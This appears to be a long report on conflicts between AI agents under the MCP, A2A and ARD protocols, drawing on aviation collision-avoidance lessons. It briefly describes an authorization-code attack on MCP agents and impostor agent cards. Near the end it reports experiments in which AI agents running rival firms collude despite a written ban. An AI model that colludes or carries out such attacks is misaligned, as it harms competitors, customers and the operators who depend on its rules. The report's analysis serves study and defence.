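MCP and A2A are protocols in the sense used earlier, and an ARD search service is a registry of which agents exist and what they can do. Unlike the drone registry, it does not record what the agents intend to do next.

### One task from search to result

Suppose the cost agent from the opening example wants to cut the website's group of rented machines to nine. A cloud company offers a hosting agent that manages such groups. If both sides use all three standards, the task goes through these steps:

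1. **Search.** The cost agent describes what it needs to an ARD search service. The service looks for matching entries, and can also take account of who published each one and how much others use it.
2. **Card.** The cost agent fetches the hosting agent's card from a standard address on the cloud company's website. It checks that they have a message format and a protocol version in common. If the card has a digital signature, the cost agent can check that too.
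3. **Credentials.** The cost agent's owner gets a key or access token from the cloud company. A2A does not cover how.
4. **Request.** The cost agent asks for nine machines and attaches its credentials. The hosting agent checks who is asking and whether that client may use this skill. It then refuses the request or opens a task.
5. **Work.** The hosting agent calls the cloud company's resizing tool through MCP. The MCP server checks that it supports the protocol version and, if it uses authorization, that the hosting agent has permission.
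6. **Progress.** The cost agent asks for updates or subscribes to them. It can also ask to cancel the task, but A2A does not guarantee that this will work.
7. **Result.** The hosting agent marks the task as completed and attaches an artifact, such as a note that nine machines are running.

In the last step, the hosting agent reports on its own success. To verify that report, the cost agent has to count the machines itself.

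### Two tasks for the same machines

Suppose the reliability agent finds the same hosting agent and asks for thirteen machines. It has valid credentials and permission to resize the group, so its request passes every check as well. The hosting agent sets the group to nine, then to thirteen, and marks both tasks as completed. The cost agent soon notices that average use is too low and sends another task, and the loop continues.

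Neither agent can easily find out about the other's task. Version 1.0 of A2A has an operation for listing tasks, but it must return only those the client has permission to see. This privacy rule is sensible, since a cloud company's customers should not be able to read each other's requests. Drone operators follow nearly the opposite rule, which requires each to show its plans to any other operator with a flight nearby.

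A company that owns both agents could let each see the other's tasks. The agents would still have to work out whether the tasks clash, and A2A has no common format for describing a task's effects. One request might be for "a leaner group" and the other for "more headroom before the sale", and an agent would have to understand both to notice the clash.

The standards also provide no way to reserve the machines or choose between the two requests. A2A's operations let agents send messages; follow, list and cancel tasks; set up notifications; and fetch agent cards. An MCP server could offer a tool that locks a resource while an agent uses it, but MCP doesn't require one. ARD only helps the agent find what it is looking for.

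| | Required | Optional | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | A protocol version with each request; a way for clients to ask what a server supports | Authorization; hints about what a tool does; support for long-running tasks | Comparing requests from different clients; reserving a resource; settling a clash |
| A2A 1.0 | A card listing the agent's skills and addresses; authentication of requests; limits on which tasks a client can see | Signatures on cards; live updates; extensions that add rules | The same |
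| ARD 0.91 | A common form of description; a search function | Functions for browsing and listing entries | The same, plus any record of what agents intend |

The hosting agent is best placed to notice the clash because it receives both requests. A2A includes "rejected" among a task's final states, so the hosting agent could arbitrate by refusing one of the requests. But the cloud company would have to write the rule for choosing between them, and its customers might not know the rule.

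If the two agents used different hosting agents, only the tool that resizes the group would receive both requests. A rule in that tool, like AWS's rule of keeping the larger number, could settle requests that arrive together, whichever route they took. The best place for an arbiter may therefore be the software that controls the shared resource, and the agent protocols leave that software's design to its owner.

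Extensions can add coordination to A2A. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a card can declare an extension as required, and clients must then understand it and comply. A hosting agent could require each client to include the version number of the latest change to the group, and refuse requests with an old number, as the drone discovery service does. Each agent would then know about the other's last change before making its own. The extension would not help them choose between nine machines and thirteen, and an agent with direct access to the machines could bypass it.

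Retrying a request can also repeat its effects. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, a client whose connection breaks before it receives a response must resend the request as a new one. If the tool had already removed three machines, the second request could remove three more. The Model Context Protocol blog describes hints that servers can attach to a tool, including whether it is read-only, destructive or *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect.

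"Set the group to nine" is idempotent when one agent works alone, but repeating it may not be safe when other agents are active. Suppose the cost agent sets the group to nine but never receives the response. The reliability agent then raises it to thirteen for a sale, and the cost agent's retry cuts it back to nine. The hint was correct, but it describes only the tool, not what another agent does between the two requests.

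### Identity and permission

The signature on an agent card shows who signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. *A2A agent cards*, on specification.website, lists signatures as optional. A client that relies on them has to decide which signers to trust, where to get their keys and what to do if a signer withdraws a key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, points out that a valid signature does not prove that an agent is safe or reliable.

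A2A Protocol documentation from 2025 requires servers to authenticate every request according to the requirements on their card, and AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an anonymous summary, lists the same rule for version 1.0. But a card does not have to set any requirements, so an agent can accept requests from anyone. The Model Context Protocol also makes authorization optional.

Permission is separate from identity. A2A lets a server control access to each skill, so a hosting agent might let a client read the size of a group but not change it. The server is responsible for giving each client no more access than it needs.

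When one agent acts for another, it may be unclear whose permission counts. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the cloud data company Eon describes moving three specialist agents behind A2A. The team found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. The team would choose A2A again, but the missing identity matters for safety because a specialist agent that receives only the calling agent's identity could give a junior employee data that only managers should see.

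None of these checks can show that two plans are compatible. They cover the cost agent's identity and permissions, but the conflict also depends on what the reliability agent is doing at the same time. Both agents could have signed cards, the same owner and exactly the access their jobs require, and still undo each other's work. Revoking the cost agent's permission to resize the group would end the loop but also stop the agent from doing its job.

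Identity also helps after a conflict, because people can see whose agents were involved and the owners can agree on a fix. It could also help the robots that needed to know which neighbours followed their convention. An agent could declare the convention it follows on its card, and a signature would show who made that promise, but not whether the agent would keep it.

### Old information and false claims

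A registry entry can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. MCP servers must now attach a freshness time to tool lists and to data that agents read, which tells clients how long they may reuse a copy. Suppose the cost agent reads at noon that ten machines are running, with a freshness time of 60 seconds. Ten seconds later, the reliability agent raises the number to thirteen. At 50 seconds past noon, the cost agent can still act on the old figure without breaking any rule.

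A shorter freshness time reduces the risk but makes agents check more often. Clients can also request notifications of changes. Neither remedy is as strong as the version check for drone flights.

Owners write their own agent cards, so a card can also list skills that the agent does not have. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a survey by the directory APIs.io, graded the cards of 421 providers against A2A 1.0.0. Only 258 conformed, and software that follows the standard strictly may fail to read the other 39%. The survey checked only the format, so neither passing nor failing shows whether a card is honest or whether the agent does its job well. A client could find out more by giving the agent a small trial task whose answer the client already knows.

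An impostor could publish a card under a well-known company's name. Fetching the card from the company's own website makes this harder, as does checking the card's signature, if it has one. But a client that finds an agent through a search service may have no prior information about the owner. ARD therefore includes rules for tying an entry to its publisher and verifying the link. These rules can protect a client from someone impersonating a familiar company, but they help less when the company is genuine but untrustworthy.

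The July 2026 revision of MCP also deals with a subtler form of impersonation. Before an agent gets access to a tool, an authorization server gives it a code, which it exchanges for a token. An attacker who runs one authorization server could try to trick the agent into handing over a code from another. When a reply names the server that issued the code, the agent must now check that the name matches the server it expected, but the changelog only recommends that servers include their name. Agents must also keep each authorization server's credentials separate and never reuse them elsewhere.

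### Mismatched versions

Agents can fail to understand each other even if they use the same standard. A2A 1.0 renamed the task states, so "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and changed how messages label their contents. An old client waiting for "completed" might not recognise "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED", and could wait forever or send the task again.

Such mixtures are hard to avoid during an upgrade. The maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, but the official JavaScript toolkit did not reach general release until 22 July, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. The project has toolkits for six programming languages and does not release them all at once, so a company that builds agents in several languages may have to run both versions for months.

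The toolkits therefore include a mode that supports version 0.3, and clients can state which version they are using. If a client does not state a version, the receiving agent treats the request as version 0.3. MCP servers return an error if they do not support the version named in a request. MCP's maintainers have also promised to wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it.

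An error message is usually better than a misread reply, because it stops the task before any harm occurs and shows someone what to fix. A client that misreads a reply may continue the task with the wrong information. In the earlier experiment, the American and Indian driving models got no warning that they were following different rules.

### Rival standards and who governs them

Agents may not share a standard. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists at least six alternatives to MCP, A2A and ARD, three of which share the abbreviation ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations are engaged in a "land grab". Part of the attraction is that whoever controls how agents search can influence which services they find.

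Estimates of A2A's reach vary widely. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard and that companies use it in supply chains and financial services. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. Both figures can be right, because an organisation can back a standard without using it. Actual use matters for preventing conflicts, because a rule for preventing them that was added to A2A would not apply to agents that don't use the standard.

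MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic handed governance of MCP to the foundation in December 2025. A2A joined in August 2026. The stated aim is to let the community shape the standards and to prevent any single company from controlling them.

Shared governance should make it easier to keep the two standards compatible, and it gives anyone who wants a common rule for handling clashes an obvious place to propose one. But the foundation oversees the standards' text and the related software projects. It does not run a service that monitors agents at work, so it does not help decide whether the website gets nine machines or thirteen.

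Another group appeared on 7 December 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion published an open letter. Interoperable Context (2026) commits the group's members to supporting standards that let people move their "context", such as documents, instructions and working habits, between agents. A team could then switch to a new coding agent without explaining its codebase again, or run several agents from one knowledge base. The letter names MCP as one of the foundations but does not mention A2A. It allows that some information, such as conversation histories, may stay private.

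The members want to give customers more choice, and the letter proposes no way to resolve conflicts between agents. Shared context could still help, because if both server agents read the same instructions, their owner could add "reliability comes first when the targets conflict" once for both. The companies would in effect have built a way to distribute conventions, but only as stated rules.

### Proposals for wider infrastructure

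Some researchers want shared systems that do much more than pass messages. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose technical systems and protocols outside the agents that would serve three purposes:

- **Attributing actions.** Agents would have IDs that can link them to a responsible person or company, and certificates could vouch for how they behave.
- **Shaping interactions.** Agents could use separate channels for their traffic, people could monitor them and step in, and *commitment devices* would let agents make promises that others can rely on.
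- **Detecting and repairing harm.** People and agents could report incidents, and some services could undo an agent's actions.

Today's standards provide part of the first and second. They cover agent descriptions, logins and messaging, but leave commitment devices, incident reports and rollbacks for others to build.

Commitment devices would be the most useful of these for a conflict like the one over the machines. Suppose two companies own the agents, and both would prefer a steady eleven machines to endless changes. Each could pay a deposit that it would lose if its agent moved the group away from eleven. If the deposits were large enough, and each company made its agent take the loss into account, neither agent would gain by breaking the agreement. The companies would still have to agree on eleven, and on someone to hold the money and decide whether either agent had broken the agreement,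 which would give that person or organization much of the power of an arbiter.

Who can build such things depends on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides deployments into three tiers. Australia's Gradient Institute wrote the framework for the government's industry department, which published it in August without committing to any course of action.

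| Tier | Who sets the rules | How the server conflict might look |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | One company runs both agents and can change their targets |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Two companies' agents use one cloud platform, whose terms specify who gives way |
| Open environments | No central authority | The agents meet on the open internet and may have no rule in common |

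The examples in the last column are illustrative. The framework's main point is that an organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself at each successive tier. On the open internet, it depends on public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues set out options for each type of failure and identify who could put them into effect, but they do not prescribe particular controls.

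Reid and colleagues also explain why rules made for people may not carry over to agents. An employee who breaks a rule can lose a job, but an agent may exist only for the length of a task, so dismissal is no deterrent. Many agents may also share the same flaw because they are copies of one design. Reid and colleagues therefore want a responsible party to answer for each agent, which would give the owner a reason to prevent conflicts even if the agent has none.

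Their account of current practice suggests that agent protocols would miss many of the conflicts that occur today. They consulted some companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and startups, and found that systems designed to coordinate several agents were rare in mid-2026. The main exception was coding, where one agent hands out parts of a job to others. Elsewhere, agents working for different people in an organisation may interfere with each other through the documents, calendars and codebases they share.

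Two agents that edit the same calendar may never exchange an A2A message or look each other up in a registry. One could book a meeting room for noon and the other could move a different meeting into the same room and time, each through its own authorized connection. To prevent this, the calendar would have to reject the second booking, whatever protocols the agents use.

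## Which safeguard prevails when they disagree: lessons from aircraft separation

Agents can check for scheduling clashes themselves while a shared calendar also rejects double bookings. But safeguards inside and outside agents can also give opposite instructions. Aviation has long faced this problem because airliners rely on ground controllers and also carry their own collision-avoidance units. In 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed its unit.

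### Three layers

The *ATM Operational Concept Document* from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, divides collision prevention into three layers. ICAO presented the text to a conference in 2003 and later issued it as Doc 9854, the *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (2005).

| Layer | When it acts | What it relies on | Who has authority |
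|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic conflict management (planning ahead) | Mostly before departure, but also during long flights | Routes, schedules, and forecasts of demand and capacity | Airspace authorities, traffic managers and airlines |
| Separation provision | In flight, usually minutes ahead | Current positions and predicted paths | The "separator", which for airliners is usually a controller |
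| Collision avoidance | In the last minute or less | Direct measurements of nearby aircraft | The pilots, on the advice of a unit on board |

Planning reduces the number of conflicts that reach the controllers. Controllers then keep aircraft apart by at least a set distance, the separation minimum. They look for conflicts, choose a solution, pass it to the pilots and check that it works. Collision avoidance takes over when controllers have failed to keep aircraft separated.

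ICAO insists that everyone must know who the separator is, meaning who is responsible for keeping an aircraft away from a hazard, before separation is needed. A flight can have different separators for different hazards. For example, the pilot might be responsible for avoiding storms and the controller for avoiding other aircraft. A separator can delegate the job, but only temporarily, and both sides must know what ends the delegation.

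Another ICAO paper, *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), explains how the second and third layers should fit together. They should be independent, so that collision avoidance still works when the equipment used for separation has failed. They should also be compatible, so that neither undermines the other. For instance, collision avoidance should not activate when controllers are separating aircraft correctly. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, also cautioned that designers need to respect the differences between the layers.

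Existing equipment does not fully meet this standard. When an aircraft climbs quickly and levels off 1,000 feet below another, the two can be correctly separated, but the fast climb can still set off an alarm in the higher aircraft.

### How aircraft agree on who climbs

The standard collision-avoidance unit on large airliners is TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System ("TCAS" from here on). It works without any equipment on the ground:

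1. **Interrogation.** The unit sends out radio queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply shows how far away the other aircraft is. The unit also estimates its direction, but too roughly to work out where it is heading.
2. **Time to closest approach.** The unit divides the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart that close at 900 knots have 40 seconds left. The unit makes a similar calculation for altitude.
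3. **Traffic advisory.** If the time is short, a voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the display highlights the other aircraft. The crew should look for it and prepare to act.
4. **Resolution advisory.** If the danger remains, the unit tells the crew to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. It never tells them to turn.
5. **Coordination.** When one unit chooses to climb, it sends the other a message that rules out climbing, so the other chooses to descend. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address switches.
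6. **Monitoring.** The unit keeps measuring. It can strengthen the advisory or reverse it, and it announces when the aircraft are clear of each other.

TCAS is an in-agent safeguard, since each aircraft carries its own unit and its pilots carry out the manoeuvre. But the fifth step works only because all the units share a protocol and a rule for breaking ties, which the two discs that kept swerving towards the same wall lacked. TCAS uses transponder addresses to break ties, as the philosophers' numbers did.

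The protection also depends on the other aircraft's equipment. If the other aircraft has no TCAS but its transponder reports altitude, the equipped aircraft still gets instructions but has to make the whole manoeuvre itself. If the transponder doesn't report altitude, TCAS can only warn of traffic. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control, the Boeing heading north and the Tupolev west. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

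| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew begins to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew obeys within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
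| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Three seconds after the advisory to climb, a copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that it contradicted the controller's instruction. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls then pulled back a little, which stopped the descent from steepening. But the controller, who had heard no acknowledgement, repeated the instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left.

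Either safeguard would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, so if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed well below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, or even stayed level, the Boeing would have passed well below the Tupolev. The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but the Tupolev's crew rejected the joint plan while the Boeing's crew followed it.

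The controller was not part of that coordination and depended on the pilots to report their advisories by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving the advisory to descend, 13 seconds before the collision.

The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also found deeper causes. The company that ran the Zurich centre had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while another rested, and the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguity in ICAO's rules led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret the required procedure differently.

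The Tupolev's crew had begun to follow a controller's urgent instruction before TCAS contradicted it, and the rules were inconsistent about which to follow. It is therefore too simple to say that the crew broke a clear rule.

ICAO has since clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

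TCAS could already reverse an advisory in some circumstances, but it did not do so at Überlingen. A later version, 7.1, is better at detecting when one aircraft is not following its advisory and reversing the other aircraft's advisory. The system therefore depends less on both crews obeying, although a late reversal leaves little time to act.

### The Potomac, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes failures in all three layers.

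The planning failed first. The FAA had placed a helicopter route beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing airplane when over the river's east bank, and even closer when farther from the bank. The FAA had not designed the routes to separate helicopters from airplanes, but Army pilots assumed that staying below the published altitude would do so. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on this route and a connecting one came within 500 feet of each other 348 times.

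The helicopter was also flying too high, at 278 feet, when it collided. The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far off their altimeters could be, and the plan's 75-foot margin left little room for such errors.

Separation failed next. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet, then 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot reported having it in sight and asked for *visual separation*, in which pilots take responsibility for keeping clear of another aircraft by watching it. The controller agreed. But the jet was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified it. The crew had also missed the word "circling" because of poor radio reception, so they did not hear that the jet would turn towards a different runway from the others.

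Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported seeing an airplane and asked for visual separation.

At about the same time, the jet's TCAS sounded the alert "Traffic, traffic". The aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at 200 knots, so they were about 18 seconds from meeting. The jet was descending through roughly 450 feet, and TCAS does not command a climb or descent when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. The airline had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The jet's pilots apparently did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

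TCAS's designers set this altitude limit to prevent false alarms. In early versions, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger commands in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can signal whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these false alarms easier to avoid, but nobody lowered the limit.

The NTSB thinks a command might have prevented the collision, because the airline's crews were trained to follow one promptly even against a controller's instructions. It also simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, a newer system designed to replace TCAS, and found that modifying it to give commands at lower altitudes cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. This is strong evidence about that encounter, but a lower altitude limit could produce unnecessary commands close to the ground, where a sudden manoeuvre is dangerous. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first evaluate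 whether lowering the limit would be safe.

The helicopter had no built-in collision-avoidance system. Its crew had tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots rarely watched the tablets on these routes, and their helmets could not relay the app's sound. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), better equipment on the jet could have given its pilots a first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

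### A precedence rule that everyone knows

Überlingen shows why a combined design needs a rule for which safeguard takes precedence. Two good safeguards can be worse than one if some agents follow the first and others follow the second.

In aviation, the last layer, TCAS, takes precedence over the controller, with good reason. It measures the distance between the aircraft directly, its units on the two aircraft choose compatible manoeuvres, and it is faster. The controller at Zurich took almost eight seconds to speak the first instruction, which began only 43 seconds before the collision.

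Even so, the last layer should not always prevail. A controller can see many aircraft at once, while TCAS detects conflicts only a short way ahead. If every traffic advisory overrode the controller, pilots would often leave their assigned paths unnecessarily and could enter another aircraft's path. The precedence rule therefore covers only resolution advisories and ends when the conflict is over.

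All parties need to know the rule, including those whose instructions it overrides. Otherwise, a controller may keep repeating an instruction that the pilot is no longer supposed to follow. The parties also need to know when the rule has come into effect, which is why pilots have to report an advisory as soon as they can.

Assigning responsibility clearly is still not enough if the responsible party lacks the information it needs. Over the Potomac, the helicopter's crew had clearly accepted the job of avoiding the jet. But the controller checked by asking whether they had it in sight, and a crew looking at the wrong airplane could honestly answer yes. Asking where they saw the jet and which way it was turning would have been a better test, though an overloaded controller has little time for such questions.

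### Independence and shared failures

A second safeguard adds most when it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. Some figures, invented for illustration, show how much this matters. Suppose planning misses 1 conflict in 1,000, and on-board avoidance misses 1 in 10 of those that remain. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through both is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that 30% of the planning misses also disable avoidance. All of those get through, along with a tenth of the other 70%:

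1/1,000 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 3.7 in 10,000.

A better avoidance system would help surprisingly little. The table shows the effect of making avoidance ten times more reliable when it works, or of making shared failures ten times rarer.

| Design | Conflicts that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1.0 |
| 30% of planning misses disable avoidance | 3.7 |
| As above, but avoidance otherwise misses only 1 in 100 | 3.1 |
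| Avoidance misses 1 in 10, but only 3% of planning misses disable it | 1.3 |

The Potomac collision resembles the second row. The route was dangerous because it brought helicopters close to airplanes about to land, which are too low for TCAS to give commands. The safeguards were therefore weak in the same place. A designer who judged TCAS by how often it works on an average flight would have overestimated its value there.

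Air traffic control and TCAS also share a component, the aircraft's transponder, which replies to both ground radar and other aircraft's TCAS units. If it fails, controllers lose information about the aircraft, and other aircraft's TCAS units can't track it at all. The British flight-planning system and its backup had a more complete form of this weakness, and both shut down because of the same flight plan.

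Safety layers can share information and still be independent. ICAO allows one layer to receive information about what another is doing, as long as it can work without that information. At Überlingen, TCAS and the controller were largely independent but incompatible. If Zurich had received TCAS's advisories automatically, the controller could have stopped giving contrary instructions, and TCAS would still have worked if that connection had failed.

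The calculation above leaves out the risk of incompatibility, where the second safeguard spoils a solution that the first had found. Suppose avoidance does this, and causes a collision, in 1 of every 5,000 conflicts that planning had resolved. That adds about 2 collisions per 10,000 conflicts, so the total with independent failures rises from 1 to 3. The second safeguard is still worthwhile, since planning alone would leave 10 collisions, but it would now cause most of those that remain.

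ICAO also bars regulators from counting on collision avoidance to catch a separation method's mistakes when they calculate whether the method is safe enough. Without this rule, someone could use TCAS to justify putting aircraft closer together. In the invented example, if planners relied on avoidance and let their own miss rate rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the combined miss rate, assuming independent failures, would rise to 1 in 1,000, which is no better than careful planning without an avoidance system.

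### A safe fallback

Every safeguard has conditions in which it cannot work, so designers also have to plan for those conditions. At low altitude, TCAS stops giving commands and issues only traffic advisories, which leave the pilots to find the other aircraft by eye.

This was a poor fallback over the Potomac. The jet's pilots were making a demanding turn at night, with the helicopter's lights against the city's lights. Two aircraft on a steady collision course also appear almost motionless to each other, which makes them hard to notice. The traffic advisory announced traffic but not its location, so the crew would have had to look down at a display before looking outside.

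A fallback should work in the conditions that make it necessary and require less of the agents than the safeguard it replaces. One option at Reagan National was to hold helicopters clear of the approach until the airplane had landed. No one would have to identify an airplane in the dark, and if a radio message were lost, the helicopter would normally keep waiting. With Dresner and Stone's intersection manager, a car that receives no confirmation likewise does not enter the intersection.

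Such a fallback delays helicopters, and police and medical crews sometimes cannot wait. In March 2025, the NTSB asked the FAA to close the dangerous part of the route whenever airplanes were using runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction, and to provide an alternative route. The FAA went further and removed that part of the route from its charts. This changes the first layer, and it seems the most reliable remedy because neither the controller nor the pilots have to react in the last 20 seconds.

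People can be a fallback too, but only if they are working at the time. At Zurich, a second controller might have noticed the conflict earlier, but that controller was resting. The Washington tower had enough staff to give helicopters their own controller that night, but one person was handling both helicopters and airplanes.

### How far the lessons apply to AI agents

Aviation has a small number of certified designs. Large airliners must carry TCAS, and every unit must meet a common standard, so each unit's response to another is predictable. AI agents come from many developers, who may change a model or its instructions at any time. A test of how two agents coordinate may be out of date once someone updates either of them.

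Certification is also slow. Engineers completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but European regulators did not recognise it until March 2025, and no aircraft was using it in regular service when the NTSB finished its report in January 2026. A similar delay for AI agents would leave the standard far behind the systems it covered. It may be more realistic to certify a small, stable component, such as the tool that changes a group of servers, and let the agents that use it change freely.

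Physics also makes the problem easier for aircraft. Distance and closing speed mean the same thing to every manufacturer, and if one aircraft climbs while the other descends, they move apart. AI agents have no general equivalent. If one agent is rewriting a contract while another negotiates its price, there is no measure like the time until closest approach, and having one agent do the opposite of the other may not be safe. Designers can come close to the aircraft case for particular resources, such as a meeting room or a budget, because they can define exactly what counts as a conflict.

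Unlike an aircraft in flight, a software agent can often pause before it changes a file. An arbiter may then have minutes or hours to settle a disagreement that pilots would have to resolve in seconds. This makes a safe fallback easier to design, at least for actions that can wait.

The largest difference is that both crews in a TCAS encounter want to avoid a collision, so neither gains by lying about its altitude or ignoring an agreed manoeuvre. In a mixed-motive conflict, such as two shopping agents competing for the last ticket, each could gain by sending a false message that makes the other give way. A similar protocol for such agents would therefore need to verify claims and enforce the result.

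Of the three requirements, the precedence rule seems to transfer best because it depends least on physics. In the server example, the company could specify that a guard's minimum of ten servers overrides an arbiter's order to run nine, so that each component responds predictably to that order. Independence is harder to achieve because an agent and the component that checks it may use the same AI model or the same faulty data, and could then make the same mistake even on different machines.

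### Negotiation with oversight

Air traffic has competing interests too, mainly in planning, where a route that saves time for one party can delay another. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, propose a method that lets the parties negotiate while an outside authority steers them towards plans that work well overall. In their case study, based on a US programme for rerouting flights, the managers of different airspace sectors negotiate with each other.

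The managers bargain with credits, much as the airlines did in Im's method for ordering arrivals. For each plan, a manager takes the value of the credits it would receive and subtracts the value of those it would pay and the cost of the plan. The managers take turns announcing the plan they currently prefer. Each announcement increases the credits that manager would pay if the group adopted the plan, and the group would share those credits.

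Suppose two managers, A and B, must choose between two plans, and each values a credit as much as a minute of delay. Plan X delays only B, by four minutes, and plan Y delays only A, by six. A keeps choosing X and B keeps choosing Y, and with each choice a manager adds one credit to its net offer to the other. Once A has offered three credits and B has offered two, B would lose the equivalent of one minute under X (4 − 3) but would lose the two credits it offered under Y. B therefore switches to X, which also has the lower total delay.

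If the managers' negotiation starts to cycle, they reduce the size of each offer until they agree or become almost indifferent. The process always ends after a finite number of steps, and no manager has to disclose how much a credit is worth to them. But it can choose only from the proposed plans, which might all be bad, and it isn't guaranteed to choose the best one.

Im and colleagues therefore add an authority that repeats the following cycle:

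1. It broadcasts a *coordination factor*, which determines how much weight the managers must give to shared costs when they propose plans.
2. Each manager proposes a plan that respects its own limits.
3. The managers negotiate with credits. A form of tax on their trading lets the authority influence the outcome.
4. The authority checks whether any manager has spent more credits than it holds. If nobody has, the agreed plan stands. Otherwise, it raises the coordination factor in proportion to the shortfalls, and the managers propose new plans.

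The authority changes the conditions under which the managers propose and bargain, but it never picks the final plan. This coordination layer therefore has less power than an arbiter but more than a registry. In the case study, the managers reliably reached agreement, and the strength of the intervention affected both the plan's efficiency and how quickly they agreed. Im and colleagues also prove that the cycle ends and derive limits on its speed and on how far the result can fall short of the best one.

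The method avoids one source of the confusion at Überlingen, because the authority and the negotiators have separate roles and the negotiators make the final choice. But it is a planning tool, and an aircraft in flight cannot wait for several rounds of bargaining. A working version would need a deadline and a default plan to follow if the negotiators had not agreed by then.

It also relies on some honesty. Im and colleagues assume that the managers are self-interested but follow the procedure, and that the authority can observe or calculate their operational costs. Only the value each manager places on its credits stays private. These assumptions are reasonable for air traffic organisations under a common regulator, but much less so for AI agents from unknown owners, which could misreport their costs or leave the negotiation whenever it went against them.

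## Experiments on stated rules and enforced rules

Im and colleagues' negotiation method works only if the managers follow its procedure. Researchers can test that kind of assumption with AI agents by giving them a rule, seeing whether they follow it, then enforcing it from outside and comparing the results.

The two most direct comparisons give conflicting results on whether written rules work. In a simulated market, a written ban on collusion had almost no effect, while fines cut severe collusion from half of all runs to one in eighteen. In a test of how an agent handles confidential files, a detailed written rule prevented every violation without any enforcement.

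### Two firms and a ban on collusion

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of two competing firms that made the same two products. In each round, both agents chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes from round to round. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit.

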